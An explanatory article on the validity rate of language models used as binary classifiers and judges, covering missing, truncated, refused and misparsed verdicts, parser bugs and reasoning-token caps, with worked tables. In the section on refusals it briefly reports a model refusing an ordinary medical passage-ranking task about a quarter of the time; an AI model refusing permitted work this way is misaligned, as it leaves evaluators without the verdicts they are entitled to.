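# Validity rate: missing and unreadable verdicts when language models are used as binary classifiers

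## What is a validity rate, and why does a language model need one?

A binary classifier sorts items into two classes, such as spam and not spam, or malignant and benign. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now often used as binary classifiers because setting one up takes only a question in plain English. They sometimes return no class at all, a failure that older classifiers mostly lack. A verdict is the single label that the classifier must return for an item, and the validity rate is the number of items with a usable verdict divided by the number of items attempted.

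Suppose a shop has a rule that its customer-service chatbot must not promise refunds, and the chatbot writes to a customer, "Your $40 will be back on your card by Friday." To check this reply, the shop sends it to a second model with the rule and an instruction to answer with one word, VIOLATION or NO_VIOLATION. But the second model may return "The reply mentions money going back to the customer, which could count as a promise if" and stop there. The next few words might have given a verdict, but the output ends without one, so the shop cannot assign the reply to either class.

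Published work uses similar prompts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 models, "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." They call a model in this role a judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output. An auditor is a model that checks outputs, code or behaviour for a stated fault, as the shop's second model does.

### Scores and sentences

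A purpose-built classifier, such as a spam filter, gives each item a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.83 means spam and a score of 0.12 means not spam. Every score falls on one side or the other, so every item gets a class.

In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of classifier on the same 300 patients with masses on or near the ovary. ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the risk of cancer, classified a mass as malignant when the estimated risk passed 10%. It classified all 300 masses, 225 as malignant and 75 as benign. The researchers gave GPT-5 a written description of each mass and asked whether it was benign or malignant. GPT-5 gave no clear answer for 27 of the 300 under one prompt and for 13 under another.

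Giving every item a class does not prove that the classifications are good. Surgery showed that only 155 of the masses were malignant. A score also cannot assign a class without its inputs, and the study left out 39 patients at the start because a blood test was missing.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text can be almost anything, so a person or a program has to extract the verdict from it. In the ultrasound study, two authors did this by hand. Larger studies use a program called a parser. The parser in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of how a judge's set-up changes its decisions, searches for a label in double square brackets, then for one in single brackets. It takes the last match, so if a judge discusses both labels before deciding, its final label counts. If neither search finds anything, the output is invalid.

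Some parsers accept looser answers than others. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked models how much responsibility or blame a person deserves, with the labels "high", "medium", "low" and "no". Their parser first looks for a label inside a box that the prompt asks for. If it finds none, it accepts the last label word anywhere in the text. Since "no" is also an ordinary English word, the parser can record a verdict for a rambling answer that doesn't give one.

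The validity rate also depends on the prompt, so it describes a model, a prompt and a parser together. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a valid label for 100% of the responsibility questions when prompted to answer directly, and for 87.83% when prompted to give a step-by-step analysis first.

Some software prevents unreadable verdicts through constrained decoding, which restricts the model to generating text in an allowed format. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces a judge prompt of this type, which requires a single word, "Yes" or "No", and the software allows the model to generate only those two answers.

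### The third outcome

The usual scores for a binary classifier come from a table with two rows for the truth and two columns for the verdict. If "violation" is the positive class, the four cells are true positives (TP, violations caught), false negatives (FN, violations missed), false positives (FP, harmless replies flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless replies passed). Four scores follow:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of verdicts that are correct
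- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are real violations
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real violations that the classifier flags (doctors call this sensitivity)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of harmless items that the classifier passes

The half-finished answer to the shop has no cell in this table. Medical statisticians had the same problem with blurred scans and borderline blood tests. In 1987, Simel and colleagues proposed a six-cell table that adds two cells for inconclusive results, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023, *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the same layout.

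Here it is for 200 invented replies from the shop's bot:

| | Verdict: violation | Verdict: no violation | No usable verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True violation | 58 (TP) | 8 (FN) | 14 | 80 |
| No violation | 9 (FP) | 105 (TN) | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 67 | 113 | 20 | 200 |

The validity rate is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Accuracy now splits in two. Valid-only accuracy is the share of correct verdicts among items that received a usable verdict: 163 of 180, or 90.6%. Attempted-item accuracy is the share of correct verdicts among all items attempted, so that a missing verdict earns nothing: 163 of 200, or 81.5%. The two always stand in a fixed relation:

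attempted-item accuracy = validity rate × valid-only accuracy

A reader can work out any one of the three figures from the other two. Unlike the totals, the rows show that the auditor returned a usable verdict for 95% of the harmless replies but only 82.5% of the violations, which the shop most wants to find. Recall is 87.9% among the violations that got a verdict and 72.5% among all violations.

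The same arithmetic applies to real patients in the ultrasound study. The percentages that Soccio and colleagues published imply that, under the first prompt, GPT-5 correctly classified 112 malignant and 108 benign masses, 220 in all. That is 73.3% of the 300 cases attempted, which is the accuracy they report, and 80.6% of the 273 cases with a clear answer. Both figures describe the same GPT-5 answers and differ only in the counting rule, the decision to drop a missing verdict, score it as wrong or assign it to one of the classes.

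Some papers report only the score computed on valid outputs. Yu and colleagues also exclude invalid outputs from their accuracy, but they report a valid-output rate for every model. They explain that agreement with human labels measures how good a model's valid answers are, not how often it gives one. A model that rarely gives an extractable answer, they write, "should not be assessed from its agreement score alone". In their own data this risk was small on average, since 98.49% of all outputs from the 32 models were valid.

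Leaving invalid outputs out of an accuracy score can distort it severely. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) asked small models which of six categories of security threat applied to each of six weaknesses in 5G networks, for a total of 36 yes-or-no decisions. When each model gave its single most probable output, the best accuracy of any set-up was 83.3%, from a one-billion-parameter model whose output was invalid for four of the six weaknesses. Its score therefore covered only 12 of the 36 decisions. Six weaknesses are too few to rank models by, but a table showing accuracy alone would have put this model first.

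The rate is also worth reporting when almost no verdicts are missing. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning after an instruction to stop, one judge returned no usable label for 43 of 572,688 outputs. Readers can see from these counts that excluding the 43 outputs did not distort the agreement score.

### Wrong, undecided, refusing or unreadable

A model can fail to give the right label in several ways, and evaluations often count them all as the same error. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on multiple-choice questions about images, scores full sentences, refusals, the answer "AB" and letters outside the option set as incorrect. These replies made up only 126 of 79,680 responses, so scoring them this way barely affected the overall result. When such replies are common, it hides whether the model chose a wrong option or failed to give a valid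 answer.

A wrong verdict still counts towards the validity rate, because it is usable. If the shop's auditor returns "VIOLATION" for a harmless reply, the reply counts as a false positive, and the verdict is still valid.

A deliberate "cannot tell" is usable only if the permitted labels include it. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a judge labels claims in a machine-written encyclopedia as "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", so "insufficient" is a usable verdict. (When a judge marks a claim as refuted but explains only that the source doesn't address it, the parser changes the verdict to "insufficient".) The shop's prompt permits only two words, so "I cannot tell" leaves the shop without a verdict. The medical literature makes a similar distinction. In the scheme that Stahlmann and colleagues describe, an in-between test value is a valid result because it carries information about the patient,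 a scan too blurred to read is an invalid result, and a test with nothing recorded is a missing result.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the task. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, calls a refusal policy-based when the model justifies it by its own rules or safety policies. Such a reply is often complete and readable but contains no verdict for a better parser to extract. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore record refusals separately from malformed text. On a task that asked which of two passages from a medical collection better answered a query, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time and returned malformed output another 22.4%. Combining these rates would make it seem that the model fails to follow the format nearly half the time. The researchers also point out that refusals are more common on sensitive subjects, so an evaluation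 that drops them underrepresents those subjects.

The remaining replies are absent or unreadable because they are empty, cut off mid-sentence, or contain no label that the parser can find. An unreadable reply may still contain a decision. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) covers models that audit code and label it "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". About 5,200 of their outputs lacked the line that should give the verdict. Three other models then read the full analyses and assigned a verdict to all but 0.2 to 0.3% of them. These verdicts were split roughly evenly between the two labels. The recovery was imperfect because the resulting score depended on which model read the analyses.

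### Other names for the same measure

The validity rate has no standard name. Papers also use "valid-output rate", "response validity" and "format conformance", or report the complement, "parse failure rate". These terms are not always interchangeable. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual test of judges, reports strict format compliance separately from the valid-verdict rate, because a parser can often recover a clear verdict from a reply that breaks the requested format. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) pairs an output-validity rate with a "strict" accuracy that counts every invalid output as wrong, which is the same as attempted-item accuracy. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), on machine-written exam questions, includes an "Unusable" column beside its judges' agreement scores, because a high unusable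 rate would make the other columns meaningless.

| Name | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-output rate | Yu and colleagues | Outputs from which the parser extracts one permitted label |
| Output-validity rate | Chetvergov and colleagues | Items with a permitted first-choice label; empty replies and refusals fail |
| Valid-verdict rate | Mikhailov and colleagues | Expected verdicts that the parser recovers |
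| Strict format compliance | Mikhailov and colleagues | Outputs in exactly the requested format |
| Invalid output rate | Pourhanifeh and colleagues | Outputs that fail, including any whose explanation contradicts the label |
| Refusal rate and malformed-output rate | Bellibatlu and colleagues | Two kinds of missing verdict, kept apart |
| Unusable | *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* | Replies that are empty or that the parser cannot read |
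| Test yield | Stahlmann and colleagues | Medical test results that are either positive or negative |

In psychology and statistics, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) uses "validity" in this older sense when it notes that agreement among model judges shows reliability, not validity, and plans a comparison with human labels to check validity. The validity rate does not measure this kind of validity. An auditor that returned "NO_VIOLATION" for every reply from the shop's bot would have a validity rate of 100%, whether or not those verdicts were correct.

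## How does a verdict go missing?

To check one of its chatbot's replies, the shop's software builds a prompt from the rule and the reply and sends it to a provider, the company that runs the second model. The model generates text, the parser looks for a label in that text, and the software stores the label. The verdict can go missing at any of these steps. This table follows one request, with invented examples:

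| Step | What goes wrong | What the shop gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | The connection drops, or the shop has sent too many requests in a minute (a rate limit) | An error message |
| Provider | A safety filter blocks the prompt | A notice from the provider |
| Generation | The model refuses | "I can't assess this message." |
| Generation | The reply is empty | Nothing |
| Generation | The token cap stops the model | "The reply mentions money going back to" |
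| Generation | The model hedges | "Some customers might read this as a promise." |
| Generation | The label is outside the permitted set | "POSSIBLE_VIOLATION" |
| Generation | Two labels contradict each other | "VIOLATION. On reflection, NO_VIOLATION." |
| Parsing | The label has the wrong wrapper | The right word inside formatting that the parser rejects |
| Parsing | A field is missing | An explanation with no verdict beside it |
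| Storing | The parser misreads the label | VIOLATION, when the model wrote NO_VIOLATION |

In the last row the shop does get a verdict, but not the one that the model gave.

### Requests that fail before the model answers

A dropped connection is not evidence about the model, since the same request may succeed a minute later. Evaluators handle these failures differently. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on numbers in Norwegian law such as age limits, retries failed requests. If a request still fails, the scorer labels it "uninterpretable", the same class as refusals, empty replies and answers with two numbers, and keeps it in the total. The software in *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulation, logs a failed call to the judge and moves on to the next item. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on computer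 code, stopped the whole run after a transport failure so that the software could not silently replace a failed request with a new one.

If an evaluation reports all these failures as one figure, network errors can look like model refusals. Blocks by a provider's safety filter can too, even though the filter may stop a prompt before the model processes any of it.

A model can reach its token cap before it gives a verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much LLM judges' verdicts vary, this happened in about 24% of one judge's replies and almost none of another's.

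### Replies without a clear label

Some replies arrive complete and still contain no verdict that anyone could use. Pourhanifeh and colleagues, who asked small models to sort weaknesses in 5G networks into six categories of threat, read every output by hand and found several recurring patterns:

- The reply describes the threat, or explains the categories, and never chooses one.
- The label is not one of the six. Some models gave the name of a network interface.
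- The reply gives one set of labels and later a different set.
- The explanation contradicts the label. For example, the model describes spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and then answers "tampering".
- The reply is blank, stops partway or consists only of symbols.
- The model writes computer code or unrelated text, with no label anywhere.

One of the six weaknesses lets an attacker locate a phone by linking two of its identification numbers. A model's output for this weakness was that one number was a threat, the other was a vulnerability, and neither belonged to the categories. Another model's output was "2, 3, 4, 5, 6", with the explanation that "Spoofing is a Denial of Service threat", which confuses two of the categories. Explanations and invented references did not make an output invalid if it contained a clear label.

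None of the models wrote that it could not decide, so searching these outputs for phrases such as "I am not sure" would have found none of the failures.

The smallest models failed most often. In the worst set-up, a one-billion-parameter model with worked examples in its prompt, 42 of 60 outputs (70%) were invalid. When each model gave its single most probable output, 13 of the 14 set-ups with eight-billion-parameter models had no invalid outputs. But each of those set-ups had only six outputs, which is too few to rule out a modest failure rate.

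A program would have accepted some of the outputs that Pourhanifeh and colleagues rejected. If a reply describes spoofing but ends with "tampering", a parser that checks only the final label records "tampering" and misses the contradiction. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* estimates how often such contradictions occur. The three models that read its code analyses for missing verdicts also read the analyses that stated one. For a typical model under test, they agreed with the stated verdict on 97% to 99.9% of outputs. The exception was a version of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, altered to stop it refusing. It called nearly everything "vulnerable", and the readers agreed with its stated verdict on only 63% to 66% of outputs. The readers can be wrong, but a gap this large suggests that its label and analysis often disagreed.

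The same study shows how one missing verdict can make two others unusable. It collects three verdicts of "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" for each item and takes the majority. Three verdicts always produce a majority, but if one is missing and the other two disagree, the item ends up with no verdict.

### Scores that are not on the scale

Many judges give a score, which the evaluator turns into a yes or no with a threshold, so the verdict is lost if the score is unusable. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges for a whole number from 1 to 10 and counted the replies in which their parser could not find one. They sorted these failures into four kinds: a grade in words ("Score: high"), a number off the scale (0 or 11), a range ("7–8" or "around 7"), and a reply that stopped before the score.

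| Judge | Replies with no readable score | In words | Off the scale | Range | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 31% | 24% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 28% | 21% | 11% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.8% | 22% | 19% | 12% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 30% | 22% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4% | 27% | 25% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.1% | 35% | 28% | 19% | 18% |
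| GPT-4.1 | 0.9% | 42% | 26% | 21% | 11% |

The last four columns break down each judge's failures. They are approximate because the figures for early stopping are slightly inconsistent. For Qwen3 14B, 47% of 1.8% is about 0.85% of all replies, but the researchers also report that only 0.4% of its replies reached the token cap.

Failures are rare for every judge, and the type of failure changes as they become rarer. GPT-4.1 almost always finished its reply, so most of its few failures were complete answers in the wrong form. Some of these could still be used as binary verdicts. For example, if the shop flags every score of 7 or more, "7–8" can't be read as a single score but clearly means "flag it".

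### The right label in the wrong wrapper

Evaluators often ask for the verdict in JSON, a structured data format that programs can read easily. A judge that prefers answer A would return only {"winner":"A"}. But chat models also use Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, and may put a line of three backticks above and below the JSON to mark it as code. Chat windows use these lines to display the JSON in a box, but a strict JSON parser rejects the whole reply because the backticks are not valid JSON.

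Usami and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They ran Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral, on their own hardware and gave it 102 tasks comparing two answers to a user's request. Each task had one pair of identical answers, for which the right verdict was a tie, and one pair of different answers, shown in both orders. The model made every comparison under both a neutral and a strict wording of the criterion, for a total of 612 calls. Under the neutral wording, the criterion was which response "better answers the user's request". Under the strict wording, a response could win only if it had a "material quality advantage". Both prompts ended with the same instruction to return a single JSON object.

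All 612 calls returned a complete reply. The parser rejected 211 of them, or 34.5%, because the JSON was inside Markdown fences:

| Pair | Rejected, neutral wording | Rejected, strict wording |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 22 of 102 | 0 of 102 |
| Different answers, first order | 85 of 102 | 13 of 102 |
| Different answers, reversed order | 81 of 102 | 10 of 102 |
| Total | 188 of 306 | 23 of 306 |

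Changing the wording of the criterion, which has nothing to do with formatting, raised the validity rate from 38.6% to 92.5%. Usami and colleagues do not identify the cause. The model usually followed the format under the strict wording, so the failures cannot be explained simply by an inability to follow it. The prompt alone does not explain the failures either, because two other models, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, returned valid JSON in all 1,224 of their replies to the same tasks and instructions, though their settings and the software that ran them also differed. A parser that removed the fences first would presumably have read most or all of the 211 verdicts, but the researchers have not published the replies, so nobody else can check.

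Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of the model, the chat template (the markers that separate the instructions from the reply), the criterion, the generation settings, the parser and the serving software. They write that "changing any component creates a new configuration." They had set the format rule and a 1% limit on invalid replies before the run, so they did not strip the fences afterwards and reported no accuracy for this model.

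The rejected replies were also far from random. Under the neutral wording, identical pairs made up a third of the calls but 68% of the valid verdicts (80 of 118). Scoring only the valid verdicts would mostly have tested whether the model could recognise two copies of the same text.

In other evaluations, too, the rate depends on the items. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a fixed set of search patterns failed to find an answer in models' replies to multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3 8B, the failure rate was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 25.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it was 0.0% on ARC-Challenge and 7.4% on GPQA. A validity rate measured on an easy test may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on a hard one.

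### Readable JSON with nothing in it

A reply can also pass the format check and still lack a verdict. The parser in *Reading Between The Lines* reads everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace as JSON, but does not separately check that the expected fields are there. In the shop's case, a parser like this would accept a reply with an "explanation" field and no "verdict" field, and the error would appear only when another program looked for the verdict.

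Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, found a severe case. They asked eight models to judge machine-written code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Each model had to return JSON with any errors it found, from a list of 26 types, and an overall label of correct, partially correct or incorrect. They translated the whole prompt into each language, including the JSON field names, and tried four styles of prompting. One was chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This style added JSON fields for the reasoning and for a confidence score and justification for every error.

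Most judges rarely failed to return readable JSON, but some combinations of model and setting failed often. gpt-oss-20b failed on more than 20% of prompts. Meituan's LongCat Flash Chat failed unusually often with chain of thought in every language. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B was almost perfect in most settings but failed often with chain of thought in Greek. Katzy and colleagues name three causes: malformed JSON, refusals that ignored the required format, and repetition that continued until the model reached the study's cap of 10,000 tokens.

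Qwen3-VL-235B had a second problem that a parser would not detect. With chain of thought, more than 60% of its replies in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch were well-formed JSON with empty fields. A validity rate that counted every readable reply could therefore be high in Dutch even though fewer than one reply in five contained a judgement. Empty fields could also be worse than a missing verdict, because a program that read only the list of errors would treat an empty list as a verdict that the comment was flawless.

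Broken JSON can also contain a usable answer. In *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), models had to select evidence sentences by identifier. Of 70 replies, 48 were plain JSON, 16 had JSON embedded in other text and 6 had invalid JSON. The selections were still readable in five of the six invalid replies. *WORTH Benchmark* also excluded two replies with readable JSON, from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Hy4 preview, because each cited a sentence that did not exist. Using readable JSON as the test of validity would have misclassified all seven of these replies.

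### False verdicts that look valid

Each fault described so far leaves a missing verdict, which a careful evaluator can count. When a parser extracts a verdict that the model never gave, the error does not show up in that count.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, describe how this happened to them. They were studying whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. The models answered quiz questions, and a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run of the judge produced these totals:

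| Label | Count |
|---|---|
| CORRECT | 190 |
| INCORRECT | 0 |
| RETRACTED | 10 |
| UNCLEAR | 0 |

All 200 outputs had a permitted label, so the validity rate was 100%. The model's accuracy before any objection was also 100%, which revealed the error, because a model with only 1.5 billion parameters is far too small to get a perfect score on a general-knowledge quiz. The researchers had also read some of the conversations and seen the model settle on wrong answers.

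The fault was in the parser, which checked whether the judge's output contained CORRECT before checking for INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the first check succeeded every time and the parser never reached the second. Aamir and Bin Adil changed it to match only whole words and to look for INCORRECT first. They had saved the conversations, so they only had to run the judge again, which took minutes. In the main experiment, the same model answered 46.6% of a pool of 300 questions correctly.

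The shop's labels have the same weakness, since NO_VIOLATION contains VIOLATION. In the earlier example of 200 replies, the auditor gave 67 verdicts of "violation" and 113 of "no violation". A parser that looked for VIOLATION first would store all 180 as violations. The validity rate would still be 90%, and recall among the stored verdicts would rise from 87.9% to 100%, but valid-only accuracy would fall from 90.6% to 36.7%. A shop that looked only at the validity rate and recall would think its auditor had improved.

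Matching whole words does not always help. With the labels "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable", the shorter label is a whole word inside the longer one, so the parser has to test for the longer label first or compare the entire line. *Context Over Content* (2026), in which judges label replies SAFE or UNSAFE, avoids this problem by testing for UNSAFE first. If that fails, its parser tries variant spellings, then a numerical score, and finally has another model read the reply. All 18,240 judgements received a label this way. The 100% rate is for all these steps combined, so readers cannot tell from it how many judges wrote a clear verdict.

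Each extra attempt also gives the parser another chance to find something that is not a verdict. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, looks for a score from 1 to 5 in four likely places, such as inside a box or after the word "score". If it finds none, it takes the last whole number between 1 and 5 anywhere in the reply. If a judge wrote "the answer covers only 2 of the points" and never gave a score, the parser would record a 2. A check against the permitted labels, like the one in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), would not catch this error, because 2 is a permitted score.

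Aamir and Bin Adil recommend looking for impossible results before trusting any label, such as a count of zero for an outcome that certainly occurs. This catches a parser that misreads every INCORRECT, but a parser that misreads only some replies can produce totals that look normal. For example, a simpler grading method in their study marks an answer as correct if it contains the right word, so it accepts "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" when the right answer is Mars. Its labels differed from the repaired judge's on 134 of 772 answers from one model and 170 of 792 from the other. It labelled every answer, but understated how often the models gave in by about 18 and 24 percentage points.

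## Why do reasoning models run out of tokens before they answer?

A reasoning model works through a question in writing before it answers. It may restate the question, try an approach, check the result and start again. This text is made up of reasoning tokens, which providers often hide from the customer but still count towards the same token cap as the answer. If the reasoning fills the cap, the customer gets an empty reply.

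### One cap for reasoning and answer

Suppose the shop's auditor is an older model that answers immediately. NO_VIOLATION takes only a few tokens, so the shop has set a cap of 20 tokens. The shop then switches to a reasoning model and changes nothing else in the request. The new model gets as far as "The rule forbids promising refunds. The reply tells the customer that" in its hidden reasoning before it reaches the cap. The shop receives nothing, even though the new model may well be the better auditor.

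OpenAI warns developers that a reasoning model can reach its token cap before it answers. The cap covers reasoning tokens, visible text and hidden formatting tokens, and the reasoning alone can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The company recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, then adjusting once the developer knows how many a typical prompt needs. In a forum thread titled *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, one contributor explains that "max_tokens" was renamed "max_completion_tokens" because the setting now limits all the tokens the customer pays for, including hidden ones, rather than just the length of the visible reply.

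A developer can also turn reasoning on by accident. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.8 reasons only if the request asks for it, while Claude Opus 5 reasons by default. Changing the model's name in an old request can therefore turn on reasoning under a token cap that was chosen for a bare answer. Developers cannot switch reasoning off in several newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reject requests that set the reasoning effort to "none". The newer Claude models also reason more on harder requests, so a cap that is enough for an easy item can be too small for a hard one.

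Even a very short output needs a token cap large enough for both the hidden reasoning and the visible text. According to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, the company's agent software raises the cap on small jobs, such as writing a title, for this reason.

An empty reply looks the same to a parser whatever caused it, but providers return other information along with the text. OpenAI marks an unfinished response as "incomplete", gives a reason and reports the number of reasoning tokens. With a cap of 300, the shop might see results like these invented ones:

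| Status | Reason given | Reasoning tokens | Visible text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | None | 180 | "NO_VIOLATION" | The model finished |
| Incomplete | max_output_tokens | 300 | None | The cap stopped the reasoning |
| Incomplete | max_output_tokens | 260 | "The reply mentions money going back to" | The cap stopped the answer |
| Incomplete | Content filter | 90 | None | A filter interrupted the response |

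The shop could not tell from the visible text alone whether it needed a larger cap or had run into a content filter. A reason of "max_output_tokens" also appears when a response fills the model's context window, the most text the model can handle at once. Raising the cap would not help in that case.

Some providers let an evaluator see how far the model's reasoning got before it stopped. Together AI's *Reasoning*, for example, describes a service that returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields.

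### The truncation formula

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, worked out how much accuracy a shared cap costs. Let L be the natural length of a reply, meaning the number of tokens the model would generate if nothing stopped it, and let b be the cap. The truncation rate is the probability that the natural length exceeds the cap:

truncation rate = P(L > b)

Every reply either finishes or runs into the cap, so overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two groups:

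accuracy(b) = P(L ≤ b) × (accuracy when finished) + P(L > b) × (accuracy when cut off)

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that can answer with or without reasoning, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens, only 37.4% of the replies finished. The model got 99.0% of those right, compared with 31.8% of the replies that the cap cut off:

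accuracy(512) = 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

With reasoning off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same cap, averaging 152 tokens per reply. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a standard identity, but it separates wrong answers from unfinished replies as explanations for the low score. The model was almost always right when it finished, so the low score came from the 62.6% of replies that hit the cap first.

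GSM8K is a mathematics test, not a yes-or-no task, which affects the last term of the formula. To score a truncated reply, the researchers' software looked for a number in a box, then for a phrase that marks a final answer, and if it found neither, took the last number in the text. Unfinished arithmetic can already contain the right number, which presumably explains much of the 31.8%. A strict parser for yes-or-no verdicts would find nothing in a truncated reply, so the last term would be zero, and the same truncation rate would give an accuracy of 0.374 × 99.0%, or 37.0%. This is the earlier relation, validity rate times valid-only accuracy.

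A lenient parser that took a stray "yes" or "no" from the unfinished reasoning would hide the problem. If those verdicts were right half the time, accuracy would be 68.3%, even though 62.6% of the replies were cut off.

The 99.0% probably also overstates the model's accuracy. Replies that finish within 512 tokens are likely to be for easier questions, so accuracy among finished replies may fall as a larger cap lets replies to harder questions finish.

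Nie and colleagues also tried five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and looked for the lowest token cap at which reasoning scored as well as answering directly. The cap was about 512 tokens for judging whether a logical expression is true or false, and more than 2,048 for answering yes-or-no questions about what caused an event. Both tasks need only a one-word answer, so answer length is a poor guide to the cap a reasoning model needs.

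A stronger model can do worse under a fixed cap. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B finished 0.7% of its GSM8K replies. It scored 95.5% with reasoning off and 18.4% with reasoning on, a loss of 77.1 percentage points. Nie and colleagues attribute the larger loss to model size, since the bigger models wrote longer reasoning. But Qwen3.5-9B lost about as much (77.7 points), while Qwen3-8B, an older model of nearly the same size, lost only 36.2. The generation may therefore matter more than the size. A cap that suited an older model can be far too small for its successor, and using one cap for every model can change how they rank.

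### Judges with 10 tokens and with 8,192

*SLMJury* tests small judges on a true binary task. Each judge reads a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. One setting caps the output at 10 tokens and prompts for a single word. The other caps it at 8,192 tokens and prompts for step-by-step reasoning, followed by the label in a box.

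Thirteen of the 16 judges ran at both settings. The other three, all from Microsoft's Phi-4 family, always reason before they answer. At 10 tokens they would use up the whole cap on reasoning before giving any verdict, so the researchers ran them only at 8,192. (These models also need some randomness when they choose each token, and the 10-token setting allowed none.)

These are the shares of replies with a readable verdict for a selection of the judges, each from 64,824 judgements per setting:

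| Judge | Reasoning | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Only if prompted | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Always | Not run | 100.00% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Always | Not run | 100.00% |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | Only if prompted | 99.95% | 99.84% |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | Always | Not run | 98.31% |
| Qwen3-14B | Can be on or off | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Can be on or off | 98.06% | 95.31% |
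| Llama 3.2 1B | Only if prompted | 94.02% | 97.41% |

When they had enough tokens, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus each failed to give a verdict at most three times out of 64,824. A researcher using the 10-token setting would have recorded a validity rate near zero and might have concluded that the models could not follow the instructions.

The larger cap did not help every judge. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the 16, lost about 3,040 verdicts with a cap of 8,192 tokens, more than twice as many as with a cap of 10. The published rates do not separate truncated replies from finished ones without a readable label, so either could explain the losses. The two settings also use different prompts, so the increase may not be due to the cap alone.

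### Caps of about 1,500 tokens

Even a token cap that looks generous can be too low for a reasoning model. Two studies had problems with caps of about 1,500 tokens. Both collected written answers rather than verdicts, but a judge's reasoning would use up the cap in the same way.

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who invented things such as the radio and the telephone. Two models, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7, often used up their tokens on reasoning and returned a truncated or empty answer. GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases, and MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%. The researchers then switched reasoning off for both, raised MiniMax-M2.7's cap to 3,000 tokens and collected the answers again, and the rates rose to about 95% for GLM-5.1 and 99% for MiniMax-M2.7.

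GLM-5.1's answers averaged 813 tokens even with reasoning off, more than half of its 1,500-token cap. This helps explain why the reasoning and the answer so rarely both fit within the cap. Guey and colleagues recommend a short completion check for each model before any large run, because default settings can cut off answers without warning.

O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, tested whether extracts from a knowledge base improve a model's answers. Qwen3.8-27B answered 117 questions twice, once with the extracts and once without, giving 234 replies. O'Hare set a cap of 1,536 tokens because replies came back empty below that point, but 42 of the 234 replies (17.9%) were still empty. O'Hare reran both versions of the 28 affected questions with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Three replies were still empty, so O'Hare dropped those three questions from the comparison.

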